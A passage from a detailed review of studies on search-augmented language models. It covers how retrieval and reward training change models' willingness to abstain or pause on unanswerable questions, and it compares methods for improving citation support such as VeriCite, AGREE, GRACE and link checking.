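| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

For Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, Rashtchian and Juan report how often it answered wrongly, not how often it abstained. Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no text and 66.1% when it had insufficient text.

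Joren and colleagues present the last column of the table as the rate with retrieval, but it seems to cover only the questions with insufficient context. Their accuracy figures imply that Claude answered between 51% and 64% of all questions correctly in each of the three sets, so it can't have declined 52% of them. If the column is limited in this way, the fall is harder to excuse, because the retrieved text didn't contain the answer. But the size of the fall is then uncertain, because the two columns cover different groups of questions.

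Gemini's fall from 100% is also unusual. The 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model without search has good reason to decline because its knowledge may be out of date. With insufficient text, Gemini answered 41.2% of the FreshQA questions correctly. If it declined 18.6% of the same questions, it got about 40% wrong, so its extra answers were nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

Retrieval didn't reduce abstention in every case. Mistral 7B, a small open model, declined 29.8% of Musique questions without text and 11.8% with it, but on HotpotQA its rate rose slightly, from 7.6% to 9.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the presence of any text may raise a model's confidence. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates describe only that generation.

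### Right answers from insufficient text

A strict rule of declining whenever a question's context is insufficient would remove correct answers as well as wrong ones, because the larger models in the study answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly.

Joren and colleagues think that the models already knew many of these answers from training. In other cases, the text supplied one fact and the model remembered the other. For example, the text might list the actresses in a film, while the model remembered which of them had a role in a particular television series. Some questions, such as those with a yes or no answer, were easy to guess, and the automatic checks made some mistakes. If a correct answer of this kind has a citation, the cited page won't fully support it. This could explain some of the correct but poorly supported answers that Oumi found in AI Overviews.

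How many correct answers a strict rule would lose depends on the questions. On Musique, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 49.5% of the questions with insufficient context. On the 115 examples that people had labelled, which the researchers chose to be hard, it answered only 9.6% of such questions correctly and 40.4% wrongly. Declining them all would have prevented about four wrong answers for each right one lost. GPT-4o got 23.1% right and 15.4% wrong, so the same rule would have lost more right answers than it prevented wrong ones. The percentages for the labelled examples are rough, because only about 52 of the 115 had insufficient context.

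### What happened when models could search

The models in that study could not choose whether to receive text. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let models decide when to search. They tested nine models, none of them Gemini models, with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions. Half the questions were unanswerable, and the researchers matched the two halves for subject and length. In the main test, the models could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

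A response to an unanswerable question counted as correct if the model declined, asked for clarification, corrected the false premise or expressed enough doubt. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and its grades matched a human reviewer's on 84 out of 100.

| Type of question | Unanswerable example | Correct answers to answerable questions, without and with search | Correct pauses on unanswerable questions, without and with search |
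|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
| Missing detail | What is the capital of Georgia? | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |
| All types | | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |

Xie and colleagues report that search improved answer accuracy by 24.0% and reduced correct pausing by 12.8%. These are relative changes, equal to a rise of 13.3 percentage points and a fall of 7.0. Which type of question looks worst also depends on the measure used. They name questions with a missing detail, where pausing fell by about a fifth of its original rate, but the largest fall in percentage points was on questions with false premises (8.9 points).

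Even the 7-point fall overstates the change for most models. Hermes3-3B, the weakest at answering questions without search, dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Seven of the other eight also paused less often with search, but the eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average. The exception was Kimi-K2, a large open model, which improved by half a point. The nine separate scores without search also average about 54%, slightly less than the printed 54.7%.

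The evidence on reasoning effort is weaker still. The rate of correct pausing for OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 46.6% at the lowest reasoning setting to 45.4% at the highest. With 594 unanswerable questions, that is a difference of about seven questions and could easily be chance. The main argument against the extra reasoning here is that it nearly tripled the cost per correct response.

Xie and colleagues also gave six of the models different collections to search. They combined the costs of generating text, reading it and searching into one measure, the cost per correct response.

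| Collection | Correct answers | Correct pauses | Relative cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 1.2 |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 3.6 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 1.2 |

Poor text made the models search much more but hardly affected how often they paused correctly. With live web search, they gave the most correct answers but paused correctly least often. Without search, the same six models paused correctly on about 52.5% of the unanswerable questions. Live search lowered that rate by about six points, and current Wikipedia lowered it by only about two. The live-search figure is more relevant to assistants such as Gemini, which search the open web. Xie and colleagues suggest that the web's mixture of conflicting signals makes it harder to recognise an unanswerable question.

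Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model pauses. GPT-4o-mini became worse at pausing after a series of answerable questions, but its performance held steady after unanswerable ones. So after getting several good answers, a user may be more likely to get a bad answer to an unanswerable question.

### How the total can improve while one kind of error grows

Suppose people ask an assistant 100 questions, 70 answerable and 30 not. Applying the rates from Xie and colleagues' main test gives these results, rounded to whole questions.

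| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly (out of 70) | 39 | 48 |
| Unanswerable questions on which the assistant pauses (out of 30) | 16 | 14 |
| Questions handled correctly (out of 100) | 55 | 62 |
| Unanswerable questions that get an answer anyway | 14 | 16 |

Search adds nine correct answers and loses two correct pauses. A developer who looked only at the total would see an improvement of seven and might not notice the two extra answers to questions that had none. If $a$ is the share of questions that are answerable, the total changes by

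$13.3a - 7.0(1 - a)$

percentage points. This is positive whenever $a$ is above about 0.34, so search improves the total unless roughly two thirds of the questions are unanswerable. A benchmark made up only of answerable questions would show the gain and could never show the loss.

Search can still be worthwhile. Most people would accept two more bad answers to get nine more correct ones, unless a bad answer did several times as much harm as a correct one did good. The example shows why developers need to report results for the two kinds of question separately.

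### A test in which retrieval increased pausing

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found nearly the opposite effect. The researchers used the wiki for the video game *Minecraft*, which changes as the developers add items. Models could search the wiki only as it stood on March 31, 2025. The test had 700 questions that those pages could answer and 300 about items or features documented later. To check that the models hadn't learned the newer facts in training, the researchers also tested whether the models could answer the 300 questions without any text.

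One question asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 without retrieval but declined to answer when given five retrieved passages. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor isn't a recognised item and would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues count this reply as a failure, because an item missing from old pages may exist now.

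They tested 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. A single search significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of them. The result held under a more lenient rule that also accepted replies denying the item's existence.

The difference from the over-searching study probably comes from what the models would have done without text. A model that has never heard of copper horse armor may guess, but a list of armor that doesn't include copper gives it a reason not to answer. Many of Xie and colleagues' questions concern things that models already know to be unanswerable, so retrieved text can do little to make them more cautious and can mislead them in many ways. Asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 explained without search that nobody has verified a location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat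 Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania that some people have proposed as the site.

The two studies agree more closely on repeated searching. Thakur and colleagues also let models judge whether they had enough text and request up to two more rounds of retrieval. Compared with a single search, this significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 configurations, while answer accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered correct abstention. So did rewriting the search query and reordering the results by relevance together, in all 12 models tested. Engineers usually add these steps to improve a search system, and they would not see the drop in correct abstention if they tested only answer accuracy.

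### Related text that looks like an answer

One proposed cause is that models mistake text about the right subject for text that answers the question. The Atlantis reply fits this explanation, as does another example from Xie and colleagues. A user asked "Who was playing when the shooting started?" without saying which shooting. Llama 3.2 3B asked for clarification when it had no search tool, but when it had one, it found a report of a 2004 nightclub shooting in Ohio and named the band on stage.

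*CLADE* (2026) tests the idea more directly by varying how close a page comes to the answer. Some pages had nothing about the fact in question, while others gave only the broader category the answer belonged to. As an invented example, if the question asks which species of beetle a bird eats, a page of the second kind might say only that it eats beetles. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, pages with nothing about the fact raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points compared with no page, while pages with only the category raised it by 14.7 points.

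Partial information therefore cut the models' caution by about half, but they were still at least as cautious as with no page. The comparison also mixes different questions, and the ones with category pages attracted more wrong guesses even without text. In a smaller check without multiple-choice options, 17.5% to 45.0% of replies gave the category as the answer. These replies are true and the page supports them, but they don't answer the user's question.

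Text on the right subject doesn't always make a model answer. In one part of Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models received five highly ranked search passages that didn't contain the answer. When the prompt told them to abstain if the text was insufficient, they answered 1% of the questions or fewer. Related text seems to be most harmful when it includes something of the right type to be an answer, or when the model hasn't been told it may decline.

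### Few pages say that something is unknown

People write about what they know, so a search for something unknowable mostly returns pages about related facts. An assistant may then search harder because the answer is missing. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whether each retrieved document gave any sign that the question was unanswerable. For unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the documents did.

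Six models correctly paused 16% to 20% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained a sign of doubt, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them did. The documents may not explain the whole difference, because the questions differed too. A question for which every page expresses doubt is likely to be a famous mystery, and a model may have learned in training that it has no answer.

To test the cause, Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question to the collection, all explaining why the information was unavailable. Correct pausing rose by only 3.6 points on average. They note that the search may have ranked these documents too low to reach the models, or that ordinary pages may have outnumbered them. The experiment therefore supports the explanation only weakly. A stronger test would place such a document directly in the model's input and compare replies to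 the same question with and without it.

### Training that rewards only correct answers

Developers often train search agents by giving a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes this as the main method for training the strongest agents. It creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe for benchmarks, but here the incentive directly shapes the model.

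*EchoSpec* (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-7B abstained before and during training with Search-R1, a method of this kind, when the evidence needed to answer the questions had been removed. The model abstained on 47% of these questions before training. Within 100 training steps, it abstained on only 3% to 14% in three separate runs. In another test, the released version of Search-R1 abstained 5 to 15 percentage points less often than its original model on all seven sets of questions.

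This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed causes, because the same model changed after training. But it comes from one fairly small model, and it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training questions. If every training question has an answer in the collection, a model gets no practice at recognising questions that don't have one there, whatever the reward for declining.

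However, in Khan and Bhuyan's study of citations, where Search-R1 had fixed passages and couldn't search, it declined more QAMPARI questions than the model it came from. One untested explanation is that the training makes a model less willing to give up after its own search but leaves it cautious when it can't search.

### No rule for ending a search

An agent that has looked in the obvious places and found nothing needs some rule for concluding that the answer isn't available. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of documentation written by AI agents, cites earlier work suggesting that agents lack a good one. In one cited benchmark, SeekBench, agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases. Another cited study found that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking for the decisive fact.

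Xie and colleagues came closest to testing when a model should stop searching, by varying the maximum number of searches that o4-mini could run. Its correct answers peaked at about seven searches. Its rate of correct pausing fell from 52.3% to 46.3% as the limit rose from 0 to 19. A limit is a crude rule because it stops searches whether or not they are about to succeed. The result shows that longer searches can do harm, but not that a better rule would prevent it.

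Agents can also stop searching too soon. *EchoSpec* describes searches in which one or more pages make the same claim while the primary evidence lies further down the results. When one page made the claim, agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of searches. When eight pages did, they reached it in 20% to 31%, because those pages filled the top results and the agents stopped early. With eight pages, agents that missed the primary evidence accepted the claim 70% to 85% of the time. Agents that found the evidence accepted the claim 25% to 34% of the time, no more often than when only one page made the claim.

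Telling agents to search less would therefore improve some answers and make others worse. An agent should stop early when no page could answer the question and continue when the pages it has found only repeat one another, but it can't tell these cases apart by counting searches.

### Instructions to abstain when the passage is wrong

All of these causes concern text that lacks the answer. Setiawan's main experiment covers a harder case, in which the text contains a wrong answer. The experiment used questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. A program replaced the correct answer in a passage with something of the same kind. For the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?", it replaced the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. The model received this passage along with four others that didn't contain an answer.

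When told to abstain if the text lacked enough information, the models answered 41.6% of these questions on average, compared with 58.2% without the instruction. Of the answers they gave with the instruction, 63% repeated the planted name or date and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about the text first reduced the share answered only a little further, to 37.8%.

| Model | Natural Questions, answered despite the instruction | HotpotQA, answered despite the instruction |
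|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 43.1% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 19.4% |

Setiawan suggests that the rates are lower on HotpotQA because its questions require connecting facts from different passages. A replaced name often breaks the connection, which gives the model a reason to stop. Some replacements were also absurd, such as a passage that set the Republic of Indonesia against a brewery. In a sample of 200 altered passages, 13% had faults this serious, but excluding those passages hardly changed the results.

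Setiawan counts every answer as a failure, but many of the models were arguably following their instructions. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the passage about Anne Archer is sufficient context, because it gives a plausible answer and the other passages don't contradict it. A person who had never heard of the song would probably have given the same answer. Without any text, the models could answer only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so they could rarely have detected the change.

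The experiment therefore shows the limit of telling a model to abstain when it has too little information. The instruction makes the model check whether the text contains an answer, and a false passage does contain one. Setiawan also tried comparing each answer with what the model remembered and declining if the two conflicted. This lowered the answer rate on misleading passages to 13.3%, but the models also declined about half of the questions they had answered correctly from sound passages. A separate program that checked the passages against the model's memory lowered the rate about as much, to 14.0%, and lost fewer of those correct answers (31.0%). It failed when the model's memory and the altered passage contained the same wrong answer.

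Larger models store more facts, so they should have more chances to detect a false passage, but in *ClashEval* Gemini 1.5 Flash often followed the wrong document even when its own memory was correct. On the open web, an assistant can also look for a second page that contradicts the first. Setiawan's models couldn't do this because only one of their five passages contained an answer.

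## What makes cited answers better supported and models readier to pause?

Most methods improve either citations or pausing. Copying source text or checking claims against passages raises measured support, but the main tests of these methods don't measure whether a model pauses when it should. A filter that decides whether to show an answer makes the answers it shows more accurate without changing their text or links. GRACE, a training method from 2026, rewards a model both for finding evidence and for reporting when evidence is missing. It worked well with one small model and unevenly with another. Google now offers business customers a system that checks its own search results, but an August 2026 interview about it includes no test scores.

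### Deciding whether to answer

A system that declined every question with insufficient context would lose the right answers that a model completes from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore combine a sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer:

1. FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model that grades text, labels the passages as sufficient or insufficient. It reads them in chunks, and one sufficient chunk is enough.
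2. The answering model rates its confidence. Gemini and GPT-4o give their two most likely answers with a probability for each, and the system keeps the likelier one. For the open model Gemma, the researchers sample 20 responses and ask the model five times whether the answer is correct.
3. A formula fitted to questions with known answers turns the label and the confidence into a single score.
4. The system shows the answer if the score reaches a chosen threshold and abstains if it doesn't.

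Unlike the sufficiency check, the confidence rating needs a draft answer, which the user may never see.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage (the share of questions answered) and usually raises selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct). The invented figures below illustrate this for 100 questions. The last two columns give the total score with a penalty of 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer.

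| Threshold | Answers given | Correct | Selective accuracy | Correct answers withheld | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 | 20 | −60 |
| Medium | 70 | 52 | 74% | 8 | 34 | −2 |
| High | 40 | 36 | 90% | 24 | 32 | 24 |

The medium threshold works best with the smaller penalty, and the high threshold works best with the larger one. A developer can therefore adjust how cautious the system is without retraining the model.

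Compared with a threshold on confidence alone, adding the sufficiency label raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was over 5% when the model answered about 70% of the questions. If that means percentage points, about 18 more of its 350 answers were correct. Gemma gained more than 10% on the same set when it answered only the questions with the highest scores. On Musique, where Gemma got 18.4% of all questions right, adding the label made no difference because the fitted formula gave it no weight.

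The label is useful partly because models often report very high confidence in wrong answers, as *RefusalBench* found. It can distinguish between two answers with the same confidence rating when only one has sufficient passages behind it.

Apart from the correct answers it withholds, the method's main drawback is computing time. Gemma's confidence rating takes at least 25 model calls per question. The FLAMe prompt in the paper's appendix also swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", probably by mistake, so anyone who copies the method would need to check it.

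This method improves pausing. It may also raise the average level of support for its answers, because it favours questions whose passages contain an answer, but Joren and colleagues didn't measure citations.

### Copying source text first

A model can change a passage's meaning by rewording it. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, tried three prompts that make a model reuse the source's own words. With the strictest, the model only selects relevant sentences and puts them in order. A looser one also allows short linking phrases between the sentences. With the most flexible, the model drafts an answer, a reviewing step comments on its copying, support, relevance and fluency, and the model revises until the draft copies enough from the source.

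The table compares these prompts with an ordinary request for a cited answer, using scores averaged over three datasets. Two automatic checkers produced the support scores. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so a high score usually means awkward writing.

| Prompt | Support, Mistral 7B | Perplexity, Mistral 7B | Support, DeepSeek-V3 | Perplexity, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
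| Ordinary answer with citations | 60.5 | 18.8 | 74.6 | 31.3 |
| Copied sentences in a new order | 87.7 | 47.3 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Copied sentences with short links | 89.3 | 52.8 | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| Draft, review and revise | 87.3 | 21.0 | 88.9 | 26.1 |

Support rises partly because a passage always supports a sentence copied from it. The scores don't measure whether the copied sentences answer the question well. The reviewed drafts are more impressive because they are nearly as well supported as the most strictly copied answers and read much more smoothly, though they take extra rounds of writing.

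Long and colleagues then trained three small models to prefer answers that copied a lot. They used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more likely. The training set had only 365 questions with passages, and each question yielded about five pairs.

The main test used FaithEval passages that contain deliberately false information, and it counted an answer as accurate if it matched the passage. The trained models' answers matched 89% to 93% of the time, compared with 68% to 80% for the best rival method on each model. This is good evidence that the training made the models use their sources, since memory would usually have led them to a different answer.

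The size of the lead is less certain, because 241 of the 365 training examples came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues left those examples out of the test, but the copying model had still trained on examples similar to the remaining ones. The rival method Context-DPO had the same advantage on ConFiQA, a different dataset of false passages, where it beat the copying model by 5 to 8 percentage points with Llama 3 8B and roughly tied with it on Mistral 7B.

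The method produces better-supported answers and improves how models use their sources. With unaltered passages, average accuracy rose from 90.3% to 95.7%. But a model that follows its passages more closely will also repeat more of their mistakes. Setiawan's models already named Anne Archer as the singer when an altered passage gave her name, and this training would probably make such errors more common. The main experiments include no questions that the model should decline.

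### Training a model to cite and to flag

*Effective large language model adaptation for improved grounding* (Ye and Sun, 2024) describes AGREE, an early Google method that trains a model to cite passages and mark sentences that no passage supports.

To build the training data, the system retrieves passages for a question and has the model write several answers without citations. For each sentence, a separate checker then looks for a supporting passage and adds a citation only if it finds one. The researchers train the model on the answers with the best average support.

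The trained model's flags then guide further searches. If a sentence has no support, the system searches for text related to that sentence and has the model answer again. If every sentence has support, the system fetches more passages for the original question, in case the answer is incomplete.

Ye and Sun adapted two models and tested them on five datasets. The adapted models' citations were substantially better than those produced by prompting alone or by adding links afterwards, with relative improvements often above 30%. A 30% relative improvement would raise a score of 50 to 65. Three of the datasets were not used in training, so the models had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. The repeated searches also made answers more accurate, which Ye and Sun attribute to the extra passages.

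AGREE clearly improves how well the cited passages support the text, but its training data gives little reason to expect the model to rely more on its sources when writing. The checker added every training citation after the model had written the sentence, so the model may learn to produce post-rationalised citations. Ye and Sun didn't test for this, as they measured only whether the passages supported the text.

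The effect on pausing is also unclear. Readers could use a flag to see that a sentence lacks support, but AGREE uses it to start another search. The extra search adds delay, and in *DeclineCraft* extra rounds of retrieval usually made models less likely to decline questions that the pages couldn't answer.

### Checking claims after writing

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, describe a system that checks claims before it assembles the final answer. It has three stages:

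1. The model writes a cited answer from all five retrieved passages. A checker compares each statement with the passages it cites and discards unsupported statements.
2. The model considers each passage separately and decides whether it is useful. If so, the model answers the question from that passage alone. The checker again removes unsupported statements, and the system attaches the passage's number to the rest.
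3. The model combines the surviving statements into one answer, removing repetition and merging citations.

The table compares this system with an ordinary prompt for a cited answer, using average scores across the study's five open models. The scoring largely follows ALCE and combines citation recall and precision into one score.

| Questions | Correctness, ordinary prompt | Correctness, VeriCite | Citation score, ordinary prompt | Citation score, VeriCite |
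|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous facts) | 38.4 | 41.3 | 71.5 | 75.4 |
| ELI5 (explanations) | 13.6 | 11.8 | 39.4 | 52.3 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 46.4 | 46.5 | 41.3 | 52.8 |
| MuSiQue (combining facts) | 12.4 | 11.8 | 19.7 | 29.6 |

Citations improved on all four datasets. Correctness rose on one, barely changed on two and fell on ELI5, the set of explanations. All five models lost correct content there, about an eighth of it on average. Explanations often combine several facts or add background that no single passage states, so a strict checker may remove correct material along with errors.

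In one experiment, the checker improved support for the answers but had almost no effect on their correctness. When Qian and colleagues removed it but kept the rest of the system, Llama 3 8B's citation score on ASQA fell from 77.7 to 68.9, while its correctness score stayed at 41.6 after rounding.

A similar automatic checker also produces the citation scores, so a system that filters its statements this way could score well by keeping those the grader tends to accept. This probably explains only part of the gain. In a smaller test, replacing the system's checker with DeepSeek-R1, a general language model, barely changed the citation score (79.2 instead of 80.1). When Llama 3 8B checked its own statements, the score was only 73.0.

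The procedure can take up to 12 calls to the language model, compared with one for an ordinary answer, though some calls can run at the same time. The last step rewrites the answer after the checks, so any mistake it introduces can reach the reader. Qian and colleagues did not test pausing or whether altering a cited passage changes the answer. Answering from one passage at a time may make the model more likely to use that passage, but the model can still write from memory.

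### Checking that a link exists

A much simpler check can catch invented links. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a free program that automates their test and labels each link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown.

The researchers let three models use the program and replace links that failed while answering 435 questions. The table shows the share of links confirmed to be bad before and after, measured the same way.

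| Model | Before | After | Average rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 |

The 0.6% figure for GPT-5.1 may be too low. A breakdown in the same paper labels 0.6% of the model's links as dead and another 1.8% as probably invented, though it may include links that the model proposed and later dropped. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers tried 600 of these in a real browser, 89% worked or led to a page that existed behind a block.

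This only works if the model acts on the results. In an early trial, GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, sometimes through 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links didn't work.

The rounds of correction take time, and the answers may contain fewer links. GPT-5.1 gave about 11 links per question when it used the program, compared with 46 in the earlier test, although the two tests differed in other ways. Having fewer links isn't necessarily a loss if the missing ones were bad.

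The program does not directly improve an answer on any of the four tests. It removes links that could not support any claim, but a model can satisfy it by replacing an invented address with a real page on the wrong subject. A developer who wants better support therefore still needs to compare the page with the claim.

### Training that rewards evidence and pausing

Mistral 7B abstained less often, not more, after Joren and colleagues added "I don't know" to its training examples. They trained it on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages, and for 400 questions with insufficient passages, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". On Musique questions, the model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

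A version trained with no such examples never abstained. The 1,600 ordinary examples evidently taught the model to answer every question, and the other 400 only slightly offset this. According to the paper's introduction, the training can raise abstention but reduce correct answers, though this is true only when compared with the version trained purely on answers.

Trust-Align, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains citing and refusing together. It uses a large collection of preferred and rejected answers and the same preference training as the copying method. In a test by a rival team, it made models refuse far too often. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, ran that test and proposed their own method, which gives points in stages:

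1. **Format.** The model gets 0.5 points if its reply has the required parts. Otherwise it gets nothing and the scoring stops.
2. **Sufficiency.** The model must decide whether the passages contain enough evidence. A correct decision earns 1 point, and a wrong one ends the scoring at 0.5.
3. **Evidence.** If the passages are sufficient, the model gives the key sentences before it answers. A program awards points for how closely they match evidence that people have marked.
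4. **Answer or pause.** With sufficient passages, a correct answer earns further points. With insufficient ones, the model says so and keeps its 1.5 points. It may add a guess from memory with a warning, but the guess earns nothing.

To build the training data, the researchers retrieved passages for each question with several search methods. They made sure the necessary passages were present for half of the questions and replaced them with related passages that lacked the answer for the other half. A model can't do well on this data by always answering or always pausing.

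The reward still favours answering when the model is unsure. Let $q$ be the chance that the passages are sufficient and $c$ the points that the model expects for its evidence and answer. Its expected reward is $0.5 + q(1 + c)$ for answering and $0.5 + (1 - q)$ for pausing. Answering pays better when

$q > \frac{1}{2 + c}$

If $c$ is 0.5, the model should answer whenever its chance of being correct exceeds 40%. This is still a large improvement on rewarding only correct answers, where the model should answer at any chance above zero.

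The researchers tested the models on QASPER, which asks about scientific papers, and on HotpotQA. They gave each model three retrieved passages and counted a question as answerable if the passages contained the necessary evidence. In the table, the columns for answerable questions show the share of correct answers, as judged by another language model. The other columns show the share of questions on which the model correctly signalled that it lacked evidence.

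| Model | QASPER, answerable | QASPER, unanswerable | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with Trust-Align | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |
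| Search-R1-7B | 61.0% | 33.1% | 78.7% | 47.6% |

With GRACE, Qwen3-4B paused correctly more often on both datasets. On QASPER it gained about 82 correct pauses but lost about 55 correct answers, so the total rose only from 72.5% to 74.4%. On HotpotQA it improved on both kinds of question, and the total rose from 77.8% to 81.2%.

The training can also reduce pausing, as it did for Llama on HotpotQA. The untrained model declined too often and correctly answered only 27.4% of the answerable questions. GRACE overcorrected this, and the model then failed to pause on more than half of the unanswerable ones. On the other dataset, the training made Llama pause more.

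The comparison with Trust-Align needs some caution because Zhao and colleagues trained GRACE on questions from the same two datasets, while the Trust-Align models were trained on their own data. They also added three example replies, including one refusal, before each competing method's usual prompt. A fairer comparison would train both methods on the same questions. Still, Trust-Align scored only 11.5% on answerable HotpotQA questions, which is so low that an unfamiliar dataset probably doesn't fully explain it.

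A further experiment shows that answering correctly depends little on finding the right evidence. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B only for exact matches with the marked evidence and the reference answer, its correct answers on HotpotQA stayed at about 92%, but its score for matching the evidence fell from 70.4 to 21.8. Rewarding close matches evidently taught the model to extract better evidence without improving its answers.

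Zhao and colleagues compared this evidence score only among versions of GRACE, so the paper doesn't show how much the training improves on the untrained model. They also didn't alter the passages to see whether the answers changed, so the model's evidence may still be post-rationalised. The benefit to pausing is therefore better established, but pausing is defined more loosely than outright abstention, since a reply with a warning can count as a correct pause even if a wrong guess follows.

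GRACE needs no separate checker after training, so it should add less delay than VeriCite, though writing out the evidence takes some time. It mainly requires training data in which people have marked the key sentences. The researchers tested only two small models and didn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary.

Some prompts designed to improve answers also make models less likely to pause when they should. SuRe, a prompting method that summarises the passages in support of possible answers, raised DeepSeek's correct answers on HotpotQA from 68.9% to 84.1% but cut its correct pauses from 76.0% to 1.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop to the method's assumption that the passages always contain an answer.

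### What developers say they have deployed

Google's most specific public claim is about a product for businesses. In *Meet the researcher fighting AI hallucinations at Google Cloud*, an article on Google's own blog, Morange (2026) interviews Cyrus Rashtchian, a Google researcher who also worked on the study of sufficient context. The article describes Agentic RAG, a feature of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform that is in public preview, which means customers can try it before its full release. Google plans to base other search products on the feature later in 2026.

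An ordinary business system may search a company's database once and answer from whatever it finds. Agentic RAG divides a complex request into parts and sends a query for each part to a suitable database. The model then compares the results with the request and searches again if something is missing. Rashtchian says his team also prompts the model to check its own work. For example, if a shop asks for its ten best-selling products, the check could catch a mislabelled item.

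This resembles several of the laboratory methods, but their results don't apply to it. Morange gives no figures for accuracy, support, pausing or delay, and doesn't mention AGREE or a threshold for withholding answers. Self-checking can also be weaker than a separate check, as it was for Llama 3 8B in the VeriCite study. A current Gemini model is presumably a much better checker, though.

The article says the system searches until it has enough context for a definitive answer, but doesn't explain what happens when no database contains that answer. Without a good rule for giving up, more searching could make a system worse at pausing, as it did in Xie and colleagues' tests.

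Rashtchian also wants systems to understand what people leave unsaid. If someone asks a colleague "Are you in New York?", they may mean the New York office. Systems that guess intent better could ask fewer clarifying questions, though they would still need to ask about facts only the user knows.

Google's automated checks on AI Overviews have a similar purpose to VeriCite's checker. Developers who build on Gemini can no longer use Google's support scores to filter weak citations, but they can add their own link checker. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, Gemini couldn't use Google Search and an outside program in the same step, so the researchers had to check links after the answer was complete.

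Rao and colleagues also recommend letting a system cite only web addresses it has visited, as they suspect OpenAI's deep research agent does. This would prevent most invented addresses without rounds of correction.
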